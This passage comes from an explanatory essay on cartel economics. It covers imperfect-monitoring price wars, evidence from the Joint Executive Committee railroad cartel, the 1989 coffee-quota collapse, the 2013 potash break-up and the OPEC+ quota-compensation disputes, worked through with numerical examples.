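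Green and Porter let firms choose any output, so small breaches are also a problem. A producer that makes 7 units instead of 6 earns 77, a gain of 5. With L at 18.9, this is profitable unless the extra unit raises the probability of a low price by at least 26 percentage points. Green and Porter note that this is why the best quotas are usually looser than those a monopolist would choose. Members give up a little profit in normal times to make price wars rarer or shorter.

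### Punishing members known to be innocent

These price wars are odd because every member can work out that the others had no reason to cheat. When the price falls, they all know that demand was weak, yet they still punish one another for it.

Green and Porter give two reasons why members go through with a price war even when they believe nobody has cheated. First, once the price war has begun, no member can gain by restricting its output alone, just as under the grim trigger. Second, if members forgave low prices whenever they believed nobody had cheated, low prices would no longer lead to punishment. Each member would then do better by exceeding its quota, and the belief that nobody had cheated would become false.

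This explains why a policy of forgiveness would fail and why no member would forgive alone, but not why the members wouldn't agree to forgive together just once. In the example, calling off a four-round war would be worth 21 to each producer. Farrell and Maskin's point about renegotiation applies even more strongly here, because the members would be sparing partners they know to be innocent.

The objection is most serious for members who meet often and can easily renegotiate. It is weaker for a tacit arrangement, in which nobody can propose a truce without exposing the cartel. Green and Porter thought that a scheme this complicated would probably need an explicit agreement, so the cartels best able to set up such punishments may also be the most able to cancel them.

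### The best form of punishment

Green and Porter chose a simple rule in which every price war lasts the same length of time. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, looked for the best rule among those that treat all members alike. They found that members never need more than two output levels, one for cooperating and one for punishing. The price in each round determines which level they produce in the next, so price wars vary in length. The punishment may also be harsher than a return to ordinary competition.

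The best rule reserves the harshest available punishment for the prices that most strongly indicate cheating. Members could instead punish more mildly after a wider range of prices, but this would distinguish cheating from good conduct less accurately, as David Pearce explained in 1992 (quoted in *Green Porter model and APS1986*, 2010).

Suppose the two producers lower their trigger price, so that a price war follows 2 percent of rounds in which both comply and 30 percent of rounds in which one defects. They now miss more cheating, so a war must last seven rounds instead of four to deter it. But wars follow only 2 percent of cooperative rounds instead of 10 percent, and the agreement is worth 71.3 a round instead of 70.1. In the case with α = 0.3 and β = 0.6, however, harsher punishment would not make the full quotas worthwhile, because any shared punishment severe enough to deter cheating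 would still cost compliant producers 9 a round and leave them with 63.

Faster reactions can also weaken the agreement. Shorter rounds help when members see each other's output, because punishment arrives sooner, but when members see only a noisy signal, a shorter round gives them less evidence. Sannikov and Skrzypacz's *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* proves that two firms selling identical goods cannot collude at all if noisy information arrives continuously and they can adjust their output to it quickly. The result holds even if the firms can pay each other or treat each other unequally. The proof assumes that information arrives gradually, so it does not cover a sudden revelation such as a leaked sales record.

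### Communication and private information

Members who each hold part of the evidence may do better by sharing it. A firm that has lost customers cannot tell alone whether the whole market has shrunk, but it can if its rivals report their sales honestly. In 1998, Olivier Compte and, separately, Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima proved folk theorems for settings in which firms privately observe their own demand and then make public announcements. Basuchoudhary and Conlon (2013) point out in *Silence is Golden* that these results apply to players with discount factors close to 1. The results therefore show little about firms with ordinary patience.

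Basuchoudhary and Conlon found that communication can make a cartel less stable. In their model, demand is high or low at random, and only one firm knows which. The informed firm changes from round to round, and the others learn what demand was one round later. The informed firm can report demand to its partners so they can all adjust their quotas, but it can also lie.

In the running example, suppose A is equally likely to be 24 or 30. When A is 30, the informed producer should report 30, and both should make 7.5 units and earn 112.5. If it reports 24 instead, its partner makes only 6 units. The liar can then make 12 units and earn 144, a gain of 31.5. When both producers can see demand, the gain from cheating is only 14.06. The chance to lie raises the required δ from 0.58 to 0.76.

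Suppose instead that the producers agree not to discuss demand. The uninformed one always makes 6.75 units, and the informed one makes the rest of the output that maximises joint profit, adding 8.25 units when demand is high and 5.25 when it is low. The informed producer has the larger share when demand is high, so its gain from cheating is 11.4 at either level. The required δ drops to 0.53, the same as in a market where demand never changes. This exact match depends on the straight-line demand curve. The producers also lose unusually little by staying silent here, because one firm holds all the information and can adjust total output by itself. If several firms each knew something different, they might have to talk to find the right total.

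When members' costs are private, each has a reason to claim low costs, because a cartel makes the most money if the member with the lowest costs makes the sale. Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico (2002), in *Collusion and Price Rigidity*, studied firms whose prices are public but whose costs change privately each round. The cartel could discourage false claims by sometimes following low prices with a price war. But they found that in many settings patient firms do better by all charging one fixed price, whatever their costs. A fixed price sometimes wastes money by letting a high-cost firm produce, but it avoids price wars completely.

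That result assumes that punishments fall equally on every member. If members can treat one another differently, a firm that sells a lot today can give up market share later. Athey and Kyle Bagwell showed in *Optimal Collusion with Private Information* that sufficiently patient firms can use such trades to earn the highest possible joint profit when each firm's costs can take only discrete values.

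Compensation also works when prices are secret but sales are public, the situation Stigler originally described. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) found that punishments shared equally by all members cannot sustain collusion in such a market, but payments from firms that sell too much to firms that sell too little can. In the citric acid cartel of the early 1990s, a company that exceeded its quota one year had to buy product the next year from companies that had fallen short. Members have less to gain jointly from calling off compensation than from calling off a price war, because compensation moves money between them while a price war lowers profit for all of them.

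### The Joint Executive Committee

The main test of Green and Porter's theory uses the Joint Executive Committee, the railroad cartel in which Rotemberg and Saloner also looked for price wars during booms. The cartel set official rates and market shares, and operated legally until 1887. In a 2022 lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Ellison described how its manager, Albert Fink, hired people to count the railroad cars leaving Chicago. Members therefore knew roughly how much each railroad carried, but could not see whether one was secretly charging less than the official rate. Their situation was closer to Stigler's model than to Green and Porter's, in which members see the price but not one another's quantities.

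In *A Study of Cartel Stability*, Porter (1983) examined whether the railroads had switched between cooperation and competition, or whether changes in demand and costs could explain the movements in their rates. He used weekly records from January 1880 to April 1886 that gave the tonnage of grain shipped, the official rate, whether the Great Lakes were open to ships, and whether the trade press had reported a price war.

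Porter estimated demand and pricing together. The opening of the lakes took traffic from the railroads but, in his model, did not directly affect how they set rates, so he used it to estimate how rates responded to demand. Switches between cooperation and price wars changed rates but gave shippers no other reason to send more or less grain, so he used them to estimate how demand responded to rates. He first identified price wars from the press reports. Because he doubted the reports' accuracy, he then treated the state of the cartel as unknown and used the statistical model to estimate which weeks were cooperative and which were price wars.

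| Year | Weeks covered | Cooperative weeks, trade press | Cooperative weeks, Porter's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| 1881 | 52 | 15 | 26 |
| 1882 | 52 | 48 | 41 |
| 1883 | 52 | 47 | 52 |
| 1884 | 52 | 22 | 33 |
| 1885 | 52 | 12 | 26 |
| 1886 | 16 | 7 | 16 |
| Total | 328 | 203 | 246 |

Porter rejected the hypothesis that the railroads had behaved the same way throughout. Using his own classification of the weeks, he estimated that cooperation raised rates by about 72 percent, other things being equal. The average rate was about 28 cents per 100 pounds in cooperative weeks and 16 in price wars. At the start of the first war, the rate fell from 35 cents to 16 in a week, which no plausible change in costs could explain. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, later found that records in a Senate report of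 1893 closely matched Porter's classification. Green and Porter summarised his estimates as roughly one price war a year, each lasting about ten weeks.

This is strong evidence that the railroads switched between two kinds of behaviour, but weaker evidence for Green and Porter's explanation, because a cartel that kept collapsing and re-forming would have produced the same pattern. Distinguishing between the two explanations requires knowing what set off the price wars.

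Ellison took up that question in 1994. In his model, unusual demand in one week could carry over into the next, and the chance of a price war depended on whether one was already under way and on signs of possible cheating. He found that a cooperative week led to another about 97 percent of the time, while a price war had about a 7 percent chance of ending in any given week. These figures imply that wars lasted about 14 weeks on average, separated by about 38 weeks of cooperation. Porter's results had implied, puzzlingly, that the cartel could have earned more by raising its rates further. Ellison's changes removed this puzzle. He estimated that shippers were more sensitive to price than Porter had found, and that in cooperative periods the railroads charged nearly what a monopolist would.

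Ellison then looked for what triggered the price wars. They were somewhat more likely to start after one railroad had carried an unusually large share of the grain, or after total shipments had been unexpectedly high. Either could suggest that someone was offering secret discounts. High demand could also cause a price war in Rotemberg and Saloner's theory, so he tested separately whether wars followed periods when demand was predictably higher than it would soon be. The results gave that theory little support.

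The evidence for Green and Porter was better but still limited. The effects were barely significant, and the data contain only about 8 to 11 price wars. The triggers were also too weak to deter cheating, because a railroad could gain about 10 percent more market share while raising the probability of a war by only a few percentage points. Ellison suggested that Fink may have been too slow to start price wars, or may have relied on signs that the data capture only partly. Ellison also found some evidence of secret price cuts, in periods when demand looked suspiciously high at the official rate. Nobody cheats in Green and Porter's model, so the railroads may have been running a flawed version of the scheme in the model.

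Mariuzzo and Walsh read Ellison's results as showing little evidence that market shares started price wars, and more evidence that unexpected changes in total demand did. Their own study also supports the role of unexpected changes. They used grain futures, contracts that fix a price for later delivery, to measure what traders had expected grain to cost in New York. The cartel tended to become unstable when the actual price differed from that expectation. The railroads apparently adjusted their rates to changes in demand that they could foresee. For a given level of demand, their profit margins were higher when demand was about to grow and lower when it was about to shrink, as Haltiwanger and Harrington's theory predicts.

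Other economists attribute the railroad cartel's instability to causes other than confusion about cheating. Lobato and Walsh, in *Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886*, argue that the railroads could not sustain full monopoly rates in winter because they knew lake shipping would resume in spring and take away their traffic. *The JEC Revisited* (2009) points to the railroads' heavy debts, which in its model make firms less likely to maintain an agreement. A cartel of express delivery companies, all of them creditors, had no breakdowns in the same period. But two cartels are too few to separate the effect of debt from the effects of other differences between the businesses.

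## Shocks that change members unequally, and the choice to leave

Most of the earlier examples treated the two producers as identical, so a shock affected both in the same way. Real members differ in costs, capacity and need for cash, so an event that barely changes the group's gain from cooperating can still leave one member better off outside the agreement.

### Complying and staying

Each member decides whether to keep to its quota while it belongs (the compliance condition) and whether to belong at all (the participation condition). To decide whether to belong, it compares what it would earn inside with what it would earn after leaving openly. A defector profits for a round before its partners react, but a member that announces its departure does not, so its comparison leaves out that one-round gain.

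With two producers, the agreement ends when either one leaves, so each compares its profit under the quotas with the 64 it would earn without them. A producer that would earn less under the quotas will also exceed its own, because it has no future profit to lose. But a producer can gain from the agreement and still cheat. At δ = 0.5, both producers would rather earn 72 under quotas of 6 than 64 without them, yet neither would keep to its quota.

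In a larger group, the profit from leaving depends on whether the others keep their quotas. Suppose three producers share the market, with quotas of 4 units and profits of 48 each. If one leaves and the others keep their quotas, the leaver can make 8 units and earn 64, while the other two earn 32 each. Those two would earn more by giving up their quotas as well, since all three would then earn 36. A member thinking of leaving should therefore expect the agreement to collapse, which gives it good reason to stay.

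With seven members, each earns 20.6 under equal quotas. If one leaves and the other six keep their quotas, the leaver earns 47 and the rest earn 11.8 each. If the six abandon their quotas, everyone earns 9. The six therefore prefer to keep them, which rewards the member that left. They could threaten to abandon the agreement if a member leaves, but they would have reason to renegotiate once it had gone.

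### When costs or capacity change

Suppose one of the two original producers now pays 3 for each unit it makes, while the other still pays nothing. Without an agreement, the low-cost producer would make 9 units, the high-cost producer would make 6, and the price would be 9.

| Outputs (low-cost, high-cost) | Low-cost producer's profit | High-cost producer's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 (old quotas) | 72 | 54 | 126 |
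| 9 and 6 (no agreement) | 81 | 36 | 117 |
| 7.5 and 4.5 (new quotas) | 90 | 40.5 | 130.5 |

The low-cost producer would now earn more outside the agreement, although the two producers together still earn more with the old quotas than without them. The largest possible gain from cooperating has grown from 16 before the shock to 27. If the low-cost producer made all 12 units and paid the other to stop, they would have 144 to share, which is 27 more than they would earn in total without an agreement.

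New quotas could keep both producers in the agreement. If total output stays at 12, the low-cost producer will want to stay with any quota above 6.75, and the high-cost producer with any quota above 4. Preventing cheating as well requires a narrower range. At δ = 0.6, the low-cost producer's quota must be between about 7.1 and 7.6. The high-cost producer would then earn between 40 and 44 instead of 54, so it has reason to stall or to insist that its partner is bluffing.

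In the studies that Levenstein and Suslow surveyed, bargaining problems and the entry of new producers ended cartels more often than cheating did. Some price wars are part of the bargaining. In Margaret Slade's account, which they summarise, a lasting change in the market leaves members unsure of the new best price, and they learn about the new conditions during a price war before settling on new terms.

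A cartel can avoid some of this haggling by tying quotas to something measurable, but members then compete to increase that measure. *Market Structure and Supply Shocks* (Gnutzmann, Kowalewski and Śpiewanowski, 2018) describes how cartels in potash, a mineral fertiliser, have long set quotas in proportion to capacity. German firms once opened "quota mines" solely to claim a larger share. In 2016, Canada's PotashCorp produced 8.6 million tonnes, but its quota in the North American export cartel Canpotex was based on a capacity of 19.1 million.

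This spare capacity has helped the industry absorb sudden losses. Since 1970, seven mine disasters have each destroyed between 1 and 4 percent of world capacity, and Gnutzmann and colleagues found no detectable effect on potash prices. In one of them, in October 2006, Uralkali lost a mine that had supplied about 15 percent of Russia's output, yet its partnership with Belarus lasted almost seven more years. A change in members' long-term prospects can be harder to absorb. An American potash export cartel dissolved in the late 1960s after some members bought rights to newly discovered Canadian deposits and others did not. Oil producers have also disputed their shares, and a later section covers Iraq's quota dispute and the United Arab Emirates' departure from OPEC.

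### When one member loses patience

If δ falls to 0.5 for both producers, quotas of 6 just fail but slightly looser ones hold, as mentioned earlier. With equal quotas of q, the gain from defecting is 9(8 − q)²/4, and each round of cooperation is worth 2(q − 4)(8 − q) more than a round without an agreement. At δ = 0.5, all future rounds together are worth exactly one round today. Compliance therefore requires

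9(8 − q)/4 ≤ 2(q − 4), which means q ≥ 104/17, or about 6.12.

At that minimum, each producer earns only 0.03 less than with quotas of 6. Even at δ = 0.3, quotas of 6.90 would hold and earn each producer 70.4.

A general rise in interest rates would have to be extreme to threaten a small cartel. If each round lasts a year, two producers can sustain quotas of 6 until the rate reaches 89 percent. A cartel of twenty-one equal members is more vulnerable, because the quotas that maximize its joint profit fail at about 17 percent.

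Suppose δ falls to 0.3 for one producer, which is short of cash, and stays at 0.9 for the other. Quotas of 6.90 would still hold, but the patient producer would give up 1.6 a round to solve a problem that only its partner has. It might prefer to keep total output at 12 and offer its partner a larger share. The partner would need 6.70 units to comply, leaving 5.30 for the patient producer, which would then earn 63.6, less than it would with no agreement.

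If all members lose patience equally, they want the same change, but if only one does, the others have to decide how much to concede without being able to observe its patience directly. If they give more to a member that claims to be in distress, healthy members have reason to make the same claim. Whether financial distress ends cartels in practice is a statistical question, discussed later with the cartel records.

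### When outside producers grow

Outside producers benefit from the higher price without restricting their own output. If an outsider always sells 4 units, this affects the two members in the same way as a permanent fall in demand, which leaves the required δ unchanged. The agreement is in more danger if its high price causes outsiders to produce more.

Suppose a new mine will supply those 4 units if the price stays at 12, but investors will abandon it if the price falls to 8. If the producers keep their agreement, they will each earn 72 a round until the mine opens and 50 a round afterwards. If they end it now, they will each earn 64 in every round. Keeping the agreement therefore earns each producer 8 more a round before the mine opens and 14 less a round afterwards. At δ = 0.9, they do better to end the agreement at once if the mine would open within nine rounds. At δ = 0.95, the limit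 rises to nineteen rounds. Patience normally supports cooperation, but here it makes ending the agreement more attractive, because the losses from keeping it come later than the gains.

The producers could also loosen the limit instead of abandoning it. If the mine is profitable only at a price above 10, quotas of 7 would keep investors away and earn each producer 70. The producers would have to know what price the investors need and agree to give up some profit now.

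### The end of coffee quotas, July 1989

Akiyama and Varangis (1989), in *Impact of the International Coffee Agreement's Export Quota System*, report that the agreement's exporting members accounted for over 95 percent of world exports and its importing members for 85 to 90 percent of imports. Quotas limited each exporter's sales to importing members but not its sales to other countries. The agreement had already survived one large shock. Members suspended the quotas in February 1986, after a drought in Brazil sharply raised prices, and restored them in October 1987.

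The agreement was due to expire in September 1989. In February of that year, Akiyama and Varangis published a World Bank model, with which they estimated that most exporters would earn more with quotas than without them between 1990 and 2000. Brazil and Colombia would benefit because they sold so much that extra exports would lower the price of all their coffee. High-cost producers such as Ethiopia and Côte d'Ivoire would also benefit. But on these estimates, Costa Rica, Indonesia, the Philippines and Papua New Guinea failed the participation test, because their costs were low and they could more than make up for lower prices by exporting more.

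Importers also objected to how slowly quotas changed between countries and between types of coffee, and to some exporters' reported sales to non-members at discounts of up to 50 percent. The Los Angeles Times' *Talks Try to Save Coffee Prices Pact* described a deadlock between Brazil, the largest producer, and the United States, the largest consumer, after more than a year of negotiations. They disagreed mainly over how to stop the discounted sales. In the first week of July, the International Coffee Organization, which ran the agreement, suspended the quotas.

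The price of coffee fell from more than $2,000 a ton before the collapse to about $950 in 1993, according to The Independent. Foli (2015) notes in *International Coffee Agreements and the Elusive Goal of Price Stability* that the 1992 price was the lowest in twenty years. Colombia's president, Virgilio Barco, warned President George Bush that producers would lose $4 billion in the first year, according to *Bush's Pitch to Ease Coffee Nerves* in the Los Angeles Times.

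The dispute over shares is the best-supported explanation, and it accounts for the divisions among exporters and part of the importers' frustration. Analysts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Coffee Drinkers May Be in for a Quality, Price Treat* (1989) expected smaller producers, which the quotas had held back, to sell more high-quality beans to American buyers. That July, the German coffee trader Bernhard Rothfos said the agreement had failed because it could not adapt to changing market conditions, quoted in Global Coffee Report's *Information central*.

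Cheating is a less exact description of what went wrong, because the agreement set no limit on sales to non-members. *Grounds for a Price War*, in the Los Angeles Times, blamed the collapse partly on producers that undercut prices by selling surplus coffee to non-members. The organisation had tried to penalise these discounts, with little success. The non-members that mattered were buyers. Producers outside the agreement supplied under 5 percent of world exports, so they explain even less of the collapse than cheating does.

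The United States had accepted an agreement that raised the price of its coffee partly because it wanted to support the economies of coffee-growing countries, particularly Colombia (Los Angeles Times, 1994). But Washington was still expressing sympathy for Colombia after the collapse, so a loss of political interest does not fully explain why the talks failed. No single shock explains the failure either. The shares had become less acceptable over several years, and the coming expiry forced members to decide whether they still wanted them.

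### The potash break-up, July 2013

From 2005, the private Russian company Uralkali and the Belarusian state-owned company Belaruskali exported potash through a joint trader, the Belarusian Potash Company (BPC). BPC and Canpotex together controlled about 70 percent of the world's potash trade. Uralkali announced on 30 July 2013 that it was leaving BPC.

The Moscow Times' *Potash Giants End Alliance, Market in Turmoil* (2013) reported Uralkali's reasons for pulling out. A December 2012 decree by Belarus's president, Alexander Lukashenko, had ended BPC's exclusive right to export Belarusian potash, and Uralkali said Belaruskali had since made sales outside BPC. Belaruskali replied that Uralkali had not consulted it, according to The Moscow Times' *Belaruskali Says Was Not Consulted on Uralkali Pullout* (2013). In a joint statement that September, Belaruskali and Belarusian Potash Company (2013)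 said the partners had reached a compromise in June, and blamed the private interests of Uralkali's shareholders and the ambitions of some of its managers.

Uralkali predicted that the potash price would fall by 25 percent, from about $400 a tonne to below $300. According to World Bank figures compiled in *Belarus's Potash Sector* (Yeliseyeu and Autushka-Sikorski, 2015), it fell from about $390 in mid-2013 to $287 in 2014.

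Yeliseyeu and Autushka-Sikorski trace the conflict to the partners' different needs. Demand was weak in 2012, and Belarus's potash exports fell from 7.8 to 6.4 million tonnes. The country had also lost a profitable trade in oil products made from Russian crude and needed foreign currency. Lukashenko demanded that BPC match the previous year's sales. Uralkali's shareholders cared more about later profits, and the company decided to halve its output from December 2012 to March 2013 to protect the price. Uralkali eventually left, as the more patient member did in the example with unequal patience, because its partner was short of cash and wanted to sell more.

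The partners also disagreed about their shares of exports. Belaruskali supplied 60 percent of BPC's exports at the start, but its share shrank after Uralkali merged with Silvinit, another Russian producer, in 2011. Belaruskali wanted to regain some of its lost share, and wanted Uralkali to stop selling through its own trader.

Each side accused the other of cheating, and the evidence is unclear. Belaruskali said that Uralkali had sent only slightly more than 20 percent of its exports through BPC in 2012 and early 2013, but BPC had earlier reported handling 7.1 million of Uralkali's 7.3 million tonnes of exports in one year. Belarus denied selling potash outside BPC, but its recorded exports of other farm chemicals rose many times over in early 2013, and Yeliseyeu and Autushka-Sikorski suspect the increase was potash under another name. OSW's *Russia breaks off cooperation with Belarus in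 exporting potash fertilisers* (2013) also reported small independent sales by Belarus that year.

Belaruskali does not appear to have gained the most from Uralkali's restraint. Between the first halves of 2012 and 2013, Uralkali's share of world exports fell from 22 to 17 percent and Belaruskali's from 19 to 17, while the share of Canpotex and its members rose from 27 to 32. Uralkali was losing customers mostly to producers outside BPC. In its *Annual Report 2013* (2014), Uralkali blamed the loss on its policy of putting price before volume, and said it had regained its former position by the end of the year.

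The prospect of new mines gave Uralkali another possible reason to let the price fall. Yeliseyeu and Autushka-Sikorski argue that the lower price at least delayed future competitors, and investors did put several projects on hold. But this motive is easy to overstate, because two projects already faced difficulties before the break-up. The largest, BHP's Canadian mine, needed a price of around $500 to be worth finishing, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why did the price of potash plummet?* (2014), and the price was already well below that. Brazil's Vale had frozen its Argentine project in December 2012, seven months before the break-up.

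Leaving hurt Uralkali less than its rivals because its costs were lower. By its own estimates, it spent $58 to produce a tonne, compared with $86 for Belaruskali and $150 for Germany's K+S. Ignoring transport, a price drop from $390 to $287 a tonne would cut Uralkali's margin by 31 percent and K+S's by 43 percent. Bernstein Research called the decision to leave economically rational for Uralkali, as cited in Brown (2013), *Uralkali potash JV breakaway rational, could impact on K+S*.

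That judgement depends on what would have happened if Uralkali had stayed. After leaving, it needed to sell about 45 percent more to make up for the lower margin, but its output rose by only a third between 2012 and 2014. Leaving therefore probably paid only if its market share or the price would have kept falling had it stayed. Belaruskali did better than many expected. It exported 9.5 million tonnes in 2014 and earned $2.7 billion, about what it earned in 2012, when it sold a third less.

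Other explanations are political. OSW suggested that Uralkali might be pressing Belarus to sell its stake in Belaruskali, which Russian buyers had long wanted. Belsat reported a theory that Russia's leaders had coordinated the exit to gain leverage over Belarus. Belarus arrested Uralkali's chief executive that August, and Russia threatened to cut oil deliveries. These events show how political the dispute became, but they don't show what started it. Quartz's *How a determined China broke up a global fertilizer cartel* instead stresses pressure from a large buyer. OSW gives this some support, since Uralkali signed a contract on 29 July to supply China with 500,000 tonnes, a deal that BPC was to have concluded months earlier. Competition for such customers would have made the quarrel worse, but the conflict over volumes and shares was already well under way in 2012.

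The terms of cooperation remained an issue in later talks about reviving the partnership. Lukashenko insisted on equal terms (President of Belarus, *Meeting to discuss prospects for resuming Belarus-Russia cooperation in potash industry*). In November 2024, he suggested that Belarusian and Russian producers cut output by about 10 percent to raise the price (Bloomberg, *Belarus President Proposes Cutting Potash Production With Russia*, 2024). Uralkali declined to comment.

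## Rules that let a limit adjust

Members can write rules into an agreement that change the quotas when conditions change. If the two producers instead fix their quotas at 6 units regardless of demand, the future loss from defection at δ = 0.6 is 12. When a one-round boom raises the demand intercept to A, defecting gains (A − 18)²/4, which exceeds 12 once A passes 24.9, so a boom of about 4 percent is enough to break the agreement. If the quotas adjust to stay at A/4, the gain is only A²/64, and the joint-profit quotas hold until A reaches 27.7, a boom of about 15 percent.

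The difference is greater when the change in demand is permanent, because moving quotas survive a rise of any size.

| Rule | Smallest one-round rise that breaks it | Smallest permanent rise that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Quotas fixed at 6 | 3.9% | 5.0% |
| Quotas reset one round after the change | 3.9% | 5.4% |
| Quotas always at A/4 | 15.5% | None |

In a slump, a fixed quota can fail in a different way, by no longer restraining anyone. If A falls to 18, each producer would make 6 units even without an agreement. Something similar happened to oil quotas in 2026, when war kept Gulf exporters from producing what their quotas allowed. According to TASS's *OPEC+ June oil output falls 7.111 mln bpd below plan* (2026), OPEC+ members produced 27.6 million barrels a day that June, against a combined target of 34.7 million.

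### Market shares and scheduled reviews

Producers can let quotas adjust by fixing each member's share of sales and letting the total follow demand. If each producer in the example immediately matches the other's output, a producer making x units earns x(24 − 2x). This is highest at x = 6, so neither gains by making more. When A rises to 30, the best output under the same rule rises to 7.5, and the producers don't have to negotiate a new quota.

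Matching protects the agreement only if members learn about each other's sales quickly. If a round passes before they do, the defector still collects its gain of 9. A share rule also doesn't limit total output, since two producers making 8 units each would still have equal shares. And members can compete over whatever determines the shares, as the potash producers did when they opened mines to claim larger quotas.

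Scheduled reviews let members adjust quotas for lasting changes that no simple formula captures, but the old quotas stay in force until the review. As the table shows, promising to reset quotas one round after a permanent rise in demand barely helps, because members are most tempted to overproduce before the reset. Members may also expand or exaggerate their capacity before a review to win a larger quota.

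OPEC+ ran into the second problem with its first review of members' production capacity. In November 2025, its members approved a method for measuring the output each could sustain and planned to use it to set quotas for 2027. They assigned most of the measuring to an American consulting firm, DeGolyer and MacNaughton. A year later, Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler (2026) reported in *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* that Iraq had challenged its preliminary figure of 4.9 million barrels a day as too low. OPEC+ kept its existing targets and put off using the findings until June 2027, or earlier if the market allowed.

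Iraq's figure was close to the International Energy Agency's estimate of 4.87 million, according to UA.News' *Kazakhstan asks OPEC+ to raise its oil capacity assessment* (2026). Outside experts can narrow a dispute like this, but war makes their work harder. In The Straits Times' *OPEC+ braces itself for difficult 2027 oil output talks* (2026), Jorge Leon of the consultancy Rystad Energy pointed out that any country producing below its claimed capacity may plausibly call the shortfall temporary. Birbayeva (2026) reported in *Kazakhstan and Six OPEC+ Countries Reaffirm Commitment to Oil Market Stability* that unnamed sources said Kazakhstan had also disputed its figure, but that its energy ministry denied this.

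### Compensation for overproduction

Compensation rules let a member that exceeds its quota make up for it later, so one breach need not end the agreement. *Cartel Duration and Endogenous Private Monitoring and Communication* (Zhou, 2012) found that nearly half of the cartels in 57 European Commission decisions from 2002 to 2011 shared sales data and made members that sold too much compensate those that sold too little. It also estimated that such schemes made cartels last longer.

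Suppose a producer makes 9 units instead of 6, then compensates its partner by producing 3 in the next round while the partner stays at 6. The price in that round rises to 15. The offender earns 45 instead of 72, and its partner earns 90, which recovers the 18 it lost to the breach. At δ = 0.6, losing 27 next round costs the offender 16.2 today, which is more than the 9 it gained, so a producer that expected to repay would not cheat.

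But a promise to make up for overproduction by later producing less than the quota is harder to enforce than the quota itself. When the time comes to cut output, the offender can make 9 units again and earn 81 instead of 45. If that ends the agreement, it gains 36 now and loses future cooperation worth only 12. It will keep its promise only if δ is at least 0.82, compared with 0.53 for the original quota. Spreading the 3-unit cut over three rounds lowers the threshold to 0.76.

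Money works better because the partner can demand it before cooperation resumes. At δ = 0.6, a payment of more than 15 in the next round deters cheating. The offender will pay up to 20 to restore the agreement, which is worth 8 to it in the current round and the equivalent of 12 in later ones. A payment of 18, which would cover the partner's loss, falls between these limits. The citric acid producers' forced purchases were closer to this kind of payment than to a promise of lower output.

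### Kazakhstan's promised cuts

OPEC+ uses the weaker form, in which members that have produced too much publish schedules of future cuts below their quotas. Kazakhstan originally promised to compensate for its 2024 overproduction by the end of September 2025 (S&P Global, 2024), but it fell further behind. In April 2025, the daily cuts scheduled for each month added up to 1.299 million barrels a day, according to S&P Global (2025). By September the total was 2.63 million, and the deadline had moved to June 2026, according to Interfax's *OPEC+ 'volunteers' must compensate 4.8 mln bpd of overproduction by July 2026* (2025).

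Most of Kazakhstan's cuts were due near the end of the schedule. The December 2025 schedule, in Rigzone's *OPEC Receives Updated Compensation Plans* (2025), started at 83,000 barrels a day in November and reached 669,000 in June. The January 2026 schedule, in Rigzone's *OPEC Receives Updated Compensation Plans from 4 Countries* (2026), increased several of the earlier cuts and brought the 669,000 cut forward to May. Under this schedule, Kazakhstan was supposed to hold back about 107 million barrels from December to June.

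The table compares that schedule with Kazakhstan's crude output in the months with available figures. All numbers are in thousands of barrels a day, and the ceiling is the quota minus the promised cut.

| Month | Quota | Promised cut | Ceiling | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 1,569 | 131 | 1,438 | 1,522 |
| January 2026 | 1,569 | 279 | 1,290 | about 1,180 |
| February 2026 | 1,569 | 569 | 1,000 | 1,482 |
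| March 2026 | 1,569 | 569 | 1,000 | 1,733 |
| June 2026 | 1,599 | 669 | 930 | about 1,870 |

The December figure comes from OilReview's *OPEC+ посилює компенсаційні скорочення* (2026), and the February and March figures come from Trend's *Kazakhstan to increase oil output under new OPEC+ production plan* (2026). The January figure is calculated from Trend's quarterly average and is lower than OPEC's first estimate of 1.326 million.

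The June figure is also indirect. By then Kazakhstan had a new schedule, with monthly cuts of up to 879,000 barrels a day, according to TASS's *OPEC+ states to compensate for 3.797 mbd of excess oil production* (2026). TASS later reported that Kazakhstan had exceeded its June target by 1.152 million barrels a day. If the largest cut fell in June, as in the earlier schedules, the target was 720,000, output was about 1.87 million, and Kazakhstan was producing roughly 270,000 barrels a day above its quota, even before compensation cuts.

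Kazakhstan's output was below the ceiling only in January, after fires had largely shut down Tengiz, the field that produces about 40 percent of the country's oil (The Astana Times, *Tengiz Oil Field Set to Reach Full Production Later This Month*, 2026). OilReview attributes December's drop to bad weather and a drone attack on an export terminal, so neither month's drop was a decision to comply. To meet the June ceiling in the January schedule, Kazakhstan would have had to cut output by about 940,000 barrels a day, almost as much as Tengiz produces at its peak. A consortium led by the American company Chevron had just expanded that field. In October 2025 the energy minister, Yerlan Akkenzhenov, admitted that Kazakhstan could not yet fully meet its schedules.

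In June 2026, OPEC+ again extended the compensation period, this time to the end of the year, according to Interfax's *OPEC+ oil production quota to increase by 188,000 bpd in July* (2026). That October, Kazakhstan was still producing about 8 percent above its ordinary quota.

Kazakhstan's partners in OPEC+ had shown some willingness to respond to its overproduction. Sources told Reuters, in a report carried by RTÉ, that anger at the overproduction was one of the deciding factors in raising the group's output from April 2025. But higher output lowers the price for every member, including those that complied with their limits.

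Members can also count output lost for other reasons as repayment. In an earlier round of compensation, Kazakhstan offered its low August output as a contribution, although Argus Media attributed the drop to maintenance at Tengiz. War losses seem to have been treated similarly in 2026. ENGINE's *OPEC+ members update compensation plans* (2026) put Iraq 417,000 barrels a day below its quota in March and the United Arab Emirates 178,000 below. Together with the 619,000 Kazakhstan had promised for March, these shortfalls add up to exactly 1.214 million, the total compensation scheduled for that month. In April, only Kazakhstan still owed cuts, according to Fakti's *OPEC+ countries will compensate for 3.797 million barrels per day* (2026).

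Kazakhstan is an extreme case. Argus Media found that Iraq and Nigeria, which habitually overproduce, stayed below their quotas for two months in a row while other members were pressing them to compensate. But it is hard to tell how much of that restraint the scheme caused.

### Escape clauses

An escape clause lets a member exceed its limit temporarily without ending the agreement. Most of the theory on these clauses concerns trade agreements. They resemble production limits because each government would like to raise its own tariffs while the others keep theirs low, and no court can force it to comply.

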